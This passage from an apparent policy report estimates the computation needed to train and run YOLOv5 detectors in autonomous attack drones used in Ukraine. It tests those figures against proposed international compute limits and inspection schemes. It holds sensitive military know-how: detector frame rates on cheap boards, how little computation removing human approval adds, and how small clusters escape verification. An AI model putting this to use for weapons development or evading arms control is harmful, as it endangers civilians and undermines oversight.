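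Ultralytics trained the public versions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects such as people, cars and trucks. COCO has about 118,000 training images, and the program went through all of them 300 times.

| | Small version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, one image | 16.5 billion FLOP | 206 billion FLOP |
| Training on one image, three times as much | 49.5 billion FLOP | 617 billion FLOP |
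| Images processed (118,000 × 300) | 35.4 million | 35.4 million |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The largest version takes about 12 times as much computation as the small one, but the gain in accuracy is much smaller. It scores 50.7 out of 100 on Ultralytics' main measure, compared with 37.4 for the small version.

### Checking the estimate against the clock

Ultralytics also reports training times on a single V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. The small version takes about two days and the largest about eight. The estimates imply that the chip averaged 10 trillion operations a second on the small version and 32 trillion on the largest. These rates are plausible, at about 8% and 25% of the chip's peak of 125 trillion.

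The small version probably uses less of the chip because the chip spends more time waiting for images. Ultralytics' figures for related models that trace the outlines of objects support this. On the newer A100 chip, the small model of this type took 88 hours to train and an even smaller one took 80, although the small model does 3.7 times as much arithmetic per image.

The training times also set an upper limit on the computation. Running at its peak the whole time, the V100 would have done 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in two days or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in eight. The estimate is therefore at most 12 times too low for the small version and at most 4 times too low for the largest.

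A second check uses YOLOv5's second-largest version, which performs 109 billion operations per image. Ultralytics' *Multi-GPU Training with YOLOv5* reports that one pass through COCO took 20 minutes and 39 seconds on a single A100. That works out at 31 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the chip's peak. Eight A100s finished the pass in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. At that speed, 300 passes would take about 16 hours, so a university department with one such server could train this detector overnight.

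### Borrowing the first training run

Drone developers usually start from an existing model, and Ultralytics offers YOLOv5's trained weights for download. The small version has 7.2 million weights, which take up about 14 megabytes at two bytes each, roughly the size of a few phone photographs.

Suppose a developer trains this small model further, making 100 passes over 5,000 new images. At 49.5 billion operations per image, this takes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1.4% of the original training run. A V100 working at the same speed as before would finish in about 41 minutes. Labelling the images at a minute each would take 83 hours.

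A drone program's total computation is hard to define because someone else paid for the first training run, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits from it. The companies in Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom have developed more than 1,000 interception models. If each was a small model adapted in this way, they took 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, about as much as training the largest YOLOv5 once. If the companies had trained each one from scratch on a collection the size of COCO, the total would be about 70 times higher, or 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

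Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company, says it can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. According to 24 Канал, the company also says its models can train further during a mission. The full adaptation described above would be difficult to do on a drone. A Jetson Orin Nano sustaining 1 to 2 trillion operations a second would need three and a half to seven hours, while most attack drones fly for an hour at most. The software would also have to label the new images without a person. More likely, the drone makes small adjustments in flight and a computer on the ground does the rest.

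### Running the model in flight

At 30 frames a second, the small version needs about 0.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for an hour's flight. Roughly 1,000 flight hours therefore take as much computation as the training run. A million one-hour flights would take 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousand times the training compute.

Beskrestnov's highest estimate of V2U use is 1,500 flights a month, far below a million. If every V2U ran the small version for a full hour, the month's flights would take 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one and a half times the original training run. That work is spread over 1,500 separate computers, each of which only needs to be fast enough for its own camera.

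An Orin Nano can do this easily, since its peak for an ordinary network is about 33 trillion operations a second. The V2U's developers may have chosen an Orin because they wanted a larger network or sharper images. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and the work. In Ultralytics' tests on a server's main processor, the small version took 98 milliseconds per image, and a variant for images twice as wide and high took 385. At that larger image size, the largest network in the family would need 25 trillion operations a second to process 30 frames a second, which is too close to the Orin Nano's peak to be realistic.

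The peak itself is misleading because data-centre chips are most efficient when they process many images at once, whereas a drone has to process each frame as it arrives. With the small version, the V100 takes 6.4 milliseconds to process a single image, but only 0.9 milliseconds per image in a batch of 32.

Computers on the ground may do far more inference than the drones. The Avengers software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. If each stream lasted an hour and the software ran the largest YOLOv5 on every frame, it would perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a month, a hundred times as many as it took to train that network. The true figure is probably lower, because the software can skip most frames.

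Removing the person who approves an attack adds almost no computation to these totals. Once the detector has drawn its boxes, picking the highest-scoring of five takes four comparisons. A drone that waits for approval can run the same network on the same computer as one that doesn't. Molfar and AIN say that existing hardware and software can already carry out every step, so the move to full autonomy depends on what the developers decide to allow.

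### Why a Raspberry Pi tracks better than it detects

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian autonomous guidance runs on a Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Molfar and AIN, whose study the newsletter links to, attribute target detection only to the Jetson Orin.

The table supports that distinction by comparing the Pi 4's peak speed with the computation that three jobs need. Each of the Pi 4's four cores can do up to eight decimal operations per cycle, so at 1.5 gigahertz the board's peak is 48 billion operations a second. The figures for tracking and terrain matching come from the earlier examples and include additions as well as multiplications.

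| Job | Operations per second | Share of the Pi 4's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Following a marked patch, 30 frames a second | 0.1 billion | 0.2% |
| One full terrain search every 10 seconds | 0.08 billion | 0.2% |
| Detecting objects with the small YOLOv5, 30 frames a second | 495 billion | 1,030% |

At its theoretical peak, the board could run the small detector on only about three frames a second. Real programs reach a fraction of the peak, so one frame a second is a better guess. Ultralytics ran the detector on a server processor much more powerful than the Pi's, without a graphics chip, and measured only 10 frames a second with the small version and 1.3 with the largest.

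The low frame rate is a serious problem in the final approach. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour takes about 16 seconds to go from 400 metres to 40 metres from its target. In that time its software can correct the course nearly 500 times at 30 frames a second, but only 16 times at one frame a second. At the lower rate, a truck crossing the road ahead at 40 kilometres an hour would move 11 metres, more than its own length, between two frames.

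YOLOv5's "nano" version performs 4.5 billion operations per image, a little over a quarter as many as the small version. It could reach at most 11 frames a second on the Pi, and its accuracy score is only 28.0. A slow detector may still be good enough for searching. A V2U cruising at 60 kilometres an hour moves 17 metres a second, so a parked truck would appear in several frames even at one frame a second. A cheap board in the wreckage therefore makes target detection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

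### How far the estimate could be off

The first unknown is the version of the network. CSIS doesn't give the size of the YOLOv5 that the V2U reportedly runs. For the Molniya, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) mentions only object-recognition software, which could be almost any detector. The most demanding YOLOv5 option is the largest network on images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Training it on COCO would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 times as much as training the small version.

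Developers also train many models that they never put on a drone. They try different settings, find labelling mistakes and start again. A team that ran 50 experiments for each of 20 camera types would adapt the small model 1,000 times, using 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total.

Large vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, may help with the labelling by answering questions such as "Is there a truck under the trees?" Such a model breaks its input into pieces called tokens and performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. A model with 7 billion weights that turns a picture into 500 tokens and writes a 50-token answer would use 7.7 × 10¹² FLOP per picture, about 470 times as much as the small detector. Labelling all 5 million Avengers frames this way would take 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

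The computation used for simulation is harder to estimate, because developers can generate as many pictures as they like. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on computing research for drones, explains that simulation is useful because test flights are expensive, dangerous and restricted to approved airspace, and developers can't safely cause extreme weather or an enemy attack to record it.

The war has removed some of these obstacles. Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argues that Russia's daytime attacks on Kyiv in December 2026, with 60 to 65 jet drones in 48 hours, were partly tests of camera guidance. According to his account, relayed by Kryzhanivska, Russia uses videos that residents post online to see where the drones hit. If this is right, Russia is learning from real attacks on a city things that a civilian laboratory would need simulations to learn. Luzghin infers the purpose from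 the pattern of the attacks, but they may have had a purely military reason.

The next table adds up the computation for a deliberately generous program. It includes training the largest YOLOv5 from scratch and adapting the small one 1,000 times. A vision-language model also labels 5 million frames, and the small detector makes 100 training passes over another 5 million simulated images. The last two columns give the program's total if one part is 10 or 100 times larger than assumed.

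| Part | Estimate (FLOP) | Program total if this part is 10 times larger | Program total if this part is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained detector | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| Repeated experiments | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| Labelling by a large model | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| Training on simulated images | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
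| All four | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²² |

The server with eight A100s from the earlier check could do all the work in the program at its original size in about six days. If every part of the program were 100 times larger, that server would need about 21 months, while a hundred such servers would need about six days.

The program's total leaves out the computation used to train the labelling model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 7 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much as the whole program. Whether to count this in a drone's total is a matter of convention. The labelling model doesn't run on the drone, and its developers would have trained it anyway.

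The rest is modest compared with Russia's official computing capacity. Under its national AI strategy, Russia plans to raise that capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) by 2030, according to CSIS. If the strategy counts the same kind of operation and programs run at a fifth of peak speed, the starting capacity would complete the generous program in about two hours and the hundredfold version in about nine days. Dubow writes that Russia lags in frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, but is becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war. That lag is no great obstacle to military use when the models need this little computation.

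### More footage

Hale (June 2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, over 10,000 times as many as in the Avengers collection. One training pass over them would take 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP with the small YOLOv5 and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP with the largest.

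Developers have little reason to train on every frame, because a truck looks almost the same from one frame to the next. With one frame per second, a pass through the footage takes 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with the small version and 1.1 × 10²¹ with the largest. The footage would raise the total much more if developers used it to train a larger kind of model, such as one that learns from whole videos how vehicles and people move.

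### Vision-language models on board

A detector can find only the classes of object in its training data. A vision-language model could follow an instruction such as "attack the fuel truck, but not if there are people near it", which would make it much more useful and perhaps safer. It would also need far more computation, both for training and for processing each camera image.

GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that the most capable general-purpose models are too slow for many drone tasks, need too much memory, and haven't yet proved reliable under changing conditions. Smaller models are fast enough but can't handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model as capable as today's best. That estimate covers only when the model will fit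 on the drone, and the model may still be too slow to use in flight.

At one byte per weight, the 7-billion-weight model from the labelling example fills 7 of the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes of memory. The computer must read all the weights for each token it writes. It can read about 100 gigabytes a second, so it writes at most 14 tokens a second and needs more than three seconds for a 50-token answer. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour flies almost 100 metres in that time. A one-word answer would be much quicker, so the model might work as an occasional check while a small detector handles the tasks that need a faster response.

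The model's original developer would again have done most of the training. Adapting the model to 5,000 pictures in three passes would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 14 times as much as adapting the small detector but less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model originally. According to CSIS, Russian developers already build government and military applications on open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen. None of the systems in CSIS's drone case studies runs such a model on board.

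The 2026 evidence from outside the war also suggests that autonomous attack drones can use small models. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that uses a small model to pick and attack targets without human input or outside communication. Scaleout's compact vision models are also part of a project by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, which publicly tested its cheap ALMA attack drones in Sweden in January 2026.

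The clearest move toward larger models is Fury, from the American company Scout AI. Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls it a foundation model, a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Fury is supposed to coordinate a mixed fleet of aircraft, vehicles and boats according to a commander's intent. OECD's *Scout AI Raises $100M to Develop Autonomous Warfare AI System* (2026) lists it as a hazard, a category for systems that could plausibly cause harm but have not been reported to do so. There is no public sign that either army in Ukraine uses it.

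Developers can also use large models to write a drone's software without running the models on the drone. GovAI reports that American companies' safeguards make this harder for military developers, and advises the companies to watch for adversaries using their coding tools to develop drones. The finished program could be as small as one that a person wrote, so investigators could not tell from the computer in the wreckage that a large model had written it.

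### Drones that coordinate

Simple forms of group behaviour need almost no computing. For example, seven drones can divide seven targets among themselves, one each, in 5,040 ways. Adding up the flying distances for every option to find the shortest total takes about 35,000 additions, nearly 500,000 times fewer operations than the small detector needs for a single frame. Developing coordination takes a lot of computing if the drones have to learn it by trial and error.

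*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a study of civilian racing drones, gives an idea of how much computation it takes to train a flight controller. Its controller learned in simulation to fly different tracks, then trained on one track for another 100 million time steps. If such a controller has 100,000 weights and learns from each step ten times, this extra training takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, far less than training any detector. Training a controller that processes a camera image at every step takes much more computation. With a network the size of the nano YOLOv5, the same 100 million steps take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, even if the controller learns from each step only once.

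Training seven drones together from camera images for 10 billion steps each would take 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 500 times as much as training the small detector. This doesn't include simulating the flights or generating the images. The estimate assumes that the drones learn to coordinate within 10 billion steps, which nobody has shown for a task like this.

Some coordinated drones appear to be in use. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small groups of Ukrainian drones running software from the American company Swarmer decide among themselves which drone attacks first and when. It calls such swarms a "battlefield staple", a much stronger claim than the public evidence from the front supports. Even if the claim is true, a fixed rule such as "the nearest drone attacks first" could produce the same behaviour with almost no training.

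## Whether limits on computing power can reach these drones

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements that would control AI by limiting computing power. All are still proposals. Most aim to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans, not to restrict attack drones. But a drone's detector is also AI, and it may run on a chip that such an agreement would count.

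### What the agreements would limit

Nobody can reliably predict an AI model's abilities before it is trained, but developers can estimate how much computation the training will take. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes training compute as an initial filter for finding models that may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act already sets such a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, but it exempts AI used only for military purposes.

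*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all AI development above an agreed threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give that threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, which is lower than in more recent proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest ones. The other three proposals with thresholds are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Anthony Aguirre, and by Miotti and several co-authors (*A Narrow Path*).

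| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses chips above | Prohibits chips above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
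| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit in a reasonable time would therefore need a larger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

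### How inspectors would check

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company that wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP must first send an international technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the data centre, check that the company uses only approved methods, and give or refuse written permission. During training, the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

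The draft also requires governments to register every group of chips above the limit within 120 days, listing locations and serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days. These chips must be kept in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Inspectors could also use cameras and power measurements, or repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches.

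*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the owner's declared uses of the chips are real and allowed, and rule out undeclared uses. For the second task, they can compare how much computing the chips could have done with how much the owner declared. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the owner declared only 6 × 10²³, inspectors would ask about the rest.

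The same method would miss the training of a drone model. At that speed, the cluster would need less than five seconds of the month to do the computation for training the small YOLOv5. No power meter could pick that out, and Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell small violations from noise.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. An army could train drone models with much less computing power. A server with eight A100s could finish the previous section's generous program in six days. It has only about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so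 its owner wouldn't have to declare it.

### Drone models against the training limits

The next table compares the thresholds with the estimated computation for training YOLOv5 from scratch and for the generous program, which adds repeated experiments, automatic labelling and simulated images. Each figure is the threshold divided by the estimate.

| Threshold | Small YOLOv5 | Largest YOLOv5 | Generous program |
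|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 5,700 | 460 | 90 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibition) | 570,000 | 46,000 | 9,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (monitoring or prohibition) | 5.7 million | 460,000 | 90,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (prohibition) | 570 million | 46 million | 9 million |

The last column overstates how close a drone developer would come to the limits, because the limits apply to each training run and not to a whole program. Labelling images with a finished model is inference, so it wouldn't count. The Scher draft's definition of a training run does include large-scale searches for the best settings. If inspectors treated all 1,000 experiments in the program as one such search, the total would be 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still only 1/400 of the monitoring threshold.

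Even the limit of 10²¹ FLOP in the 2023 treaty proposal is 46 times the estimated computing needed to train the largest YOLOv5 model. The estimates would have to be far too low for any of these detectors to reach that limit.

Training larger kinds of model could exceed the lowest threshold. Training the largest YOLOv5 on every frame of the 500,000 hours of war footage would take about three times as much computing as the monitoring threshold, though there is little reason to do this. Training a vision-language model with 7 billion weights from scratch takes about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would need the inspectors' approval under the Scher draft.

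An army that wanted such a model could avoid the draft agreement's limits by downloading an existing one. The draft prohibits further training of older models only above 10²³ FLOP, and adapting the 7-billion-weight model to drone pictures takes roughly 290,000 times less computing. The agreement would therefore slow down only armies that needed a new large model.

### A warehouse full of Jetsons

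The limits on chips might apply more widely. The Scher draft covers "any set of AI chips" that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing capacity or memory. It defines an AI chip as one designed primarily for AI computations, including inference, but leaves the details to an unwritten annex. The Jetson Orin runs AI models, so a large enough stock of them could be covered.

The draft compares chips by multiplying their operations per second by the number of bits in the values they work on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824, so the limit of sixteen H100s comes to 253,184. Nvidia rates the Orin Nano at 67 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but only 33.5 trillion for an ordinary network, where the chip doesn't skip zeros. Multiplying 33.5 by 8 gives 268, so the limit equals about 945 Orin Nanos.

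The number is much lower when measured by memory, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, as much as 160 Orin Nanos with 8 gigabytes each. The table applies both tests to the computers found in Russian drones and to the Chinese RK3588, a possible substitute, assuming the annex would count them all as AI chips and include all their memory.

| Computer | Number that reaches the limit by speed | Number that reaches the limit by memory |
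|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX (16 GB) | 400 | 80 |
| Jetson Orin Nano (8 GB) | 945 | 160 |
| RK3588 board (8 GB) | 5,300 | 160 |
| Jetson TX2 (8 GB) | 12,200 | 160 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 (4 GB) | 165,000 | 320 |

At Beskrestnov's highest estimate of 1,500 V2U flights a month, a warehouse would reach the limit with 19 days' supply of Orin Nanos if the chips are measured by speed, or with just over three days' supply if they are measured by memory.

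The conversion is very rough. Nvidia rated the Orin Nano at 40 trillion operations a second before raising the rating with a software update that also works on older kits. At the old rating, the limit would have been about 1,580 modules. The module also has slower settings that save power, and the draft doesn't specify which setting to count.

A more basic weakness is that two sets of chips with the same total speed can have different uses. The draft limits sixteen H100s because, with fast connections, they can train a model together. A stock of 945 Orins in boxes can't train anything, and once they are on drones, each works alone. The danger of the drones depends on what each one attacks, which isn't captured by a unit that measures how much a group of chips could contribute to training.

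It is unclear whether the annex would include Jetsons. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices. The Orin has the circuits but uses ordinary low-power memory, which it shares between AI and everything else. Modern phones do the same, and many contain an AI accelerator about as fast as the Orin Nano's. If phone memory counted, a shop with 160 phones of 8 gigabytes each would have to register as an AI data centre. The annex would almost certainly exclude phones, and a rule that excluded them might easily exclude the Jetson too.

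Other parts of the draft would be unworkable for drones. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and could not destroy any without supervision. Under a literal reading, an army would break these rules every time a drone with an Orin exploded. An army would also have reason to spread its drones over many small stores in case of missile strikes. The draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid the limit, but inspectors would struggle to prove that an army had spread out its drones for that purpose.

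Registration wouldn't stop the drones from flying either. The inspections are meant to prevent large-scale training and other dangerous AI work, and the draft allows owners to keep running existing models. An army could in principle declare its Orins, let inspectors confirm that they run only a small detector, and then use them in drones that attack trucks.

Tracking the supply of new chips might matter more. Under the draft, governments would monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, or about 59 Orin Nanos, and would generally deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. China, the main route for Western parts into Russia, would help enforce this. But this is in effect an export control, and small shipments would still be hard to detect.

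Raspberry Pi-class boards would stay outside the limit on AI chips because they have ordinary processors. Even if they counted, the 40,000 boards that Russia has reportedly bought would total only about four H100-equivalents by speed. But the draft also requires sellers to get permission to export any chip made at 28 nanometres or finer to countries outside the agreement. The Raspberry Pi 4's processor is made at 28 nanometres, so sellers would need permission to export it to Russia if Russia didn't join.

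### Why a lower threshold would fail

The training threshold would have to fall below 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to cover the small YOLOv5, and it would then also cover many civilian models. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015 that students still train as an exercise, takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training YOLOv5 to find cracks in bridges takes exactly as much computation per image as training it to find tanks.

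Drone developers could still stay below such a threshold by starting from weights someone else has trained. Adapting the small model takes one-seventieth of the computation needed to train it from scratch. A limit low enough to cover this adaptation would also apply to ordinary gaming computers.

Baker and colleagues point out that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. An agreement to control stocks as small as tens of H100s would therefore have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

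Their threshold may have to fall, though. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If governments lowered the monitoring threshold at the same rate, it would reach the small YOLOv5 after about eight years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first measure to become unworkable as thresholds fall, because small facilities look like any other building. To try to avoid this, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI.

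Limits on training cannot remove models that already exist. The weights of the small YOLOv5 model have been public since 2020 and fit in an email, so a new agreement could not stop either army from using them.

### Should military AI have its own compute limits?

Baker and colleagues deliberately left small-scale AI out of these checks and consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They say this narrow scope could be seen as an advantage because it limits government overreach. Two thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than two million times the training compute of the small YOLOv5.

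If the aim is to prevent a superintelligence from escaping human control, it hardly matters that the V2U's detector falls outside the rules. Scher and colleagues even suggest narrowing their definition of AI to exclude "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems". A detector on an attack drone is an image recognition system. It may help to kill people, but it is safe in the sense they mean because it can't take control from humans.

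Baker and colleagues include limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes in their list of rules that inspectors could check, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. The drones in this war are a good example.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are more hopeful about compute limits. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), they hypothesize that computing power tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If research confirms this, they want participating countries to monitor the computing power used for military AI. They argue that a regime covering only military AI would do less harm to civilian innovation than general limits.

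One comparison from the drone cases supports the hypothesis that more computing brings more worrying abilities. Running a small detector, which lets the software find targets by itself, takes nearly 5,000 times as many operations a second as following an image patch that a pilot has marked.

Removing the person who approves an attack adds almost no computation, so a drone can become more dangerous without needing more computing power. The danger to civilians from the same software also depends on whether people send the drone over a marketplace or an empty field, and on which classes of target they tell it to attack.

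More computing can also make a drone safer for civilians. The largest YOLOv5 model is considerably more accurate than the small one, so it should mistake fewer tractors for trucks. A tight limit on computing would push developers towards the less accurate model. But armies might use a more accurate weapon more often, so more computing could either reduce or increase the overall harm to civilians.

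For small attack drones, the evidence so far is against the hypothesis, but these few cases can't refute it, and Fujimoto and Benz say it needs testing. It may hold better for the systems they discuss most, such as large language models that advise commanders or help run nuclear forces. Training those models takes enough computation that inspectors might find them.

Limiting military computing would also require distinguishing military computers from civilian ones. Ukraine's Avengers team and the makers of the Molniya both began as volunteers, and a civilian company trained the public version of YOLOv5. Fujimoto and Benz recognise this problem and compare it with that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, partly because so much biological research has both peaceful and military uses.

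### What rules on weapons would have to check

A rule against weapons that select their own targets would apply to the drones whatever their computing power. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons provides a precedent, since it bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, regardless of the laser's power.

To check such a rule for drones, an inspector would have to examine the software and determine whether it lets the drone attack an object that no person has chosen. This may depend on a single setting, which the owner could change minutes after the inspection.

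Rules on use could allow autonomous attacks only on certain targets, in certain places or for a limited time. Investigators would need to know what people had entered before launch and what the software had detected. Rules on human control would require evidence that a person had approved each target and had enough information to judge it. An army could keep these records on the ground, where the explosion can't destroy them, and show them to investigators after a disputed strike.

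Without the army's cooperation, investigators would depend on wreckage. A drone with a detector and a list of target classes but no antenna would be good grounds for suspicion, as in Zaporizhzhia, but this evidence appears only after an attack.

States have not yet agreed on any such rule. The Convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

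Most governments at the conference disagreed with Russia about existing law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour, although JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Three days before the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

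The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so Russia or any other party could still block the result.
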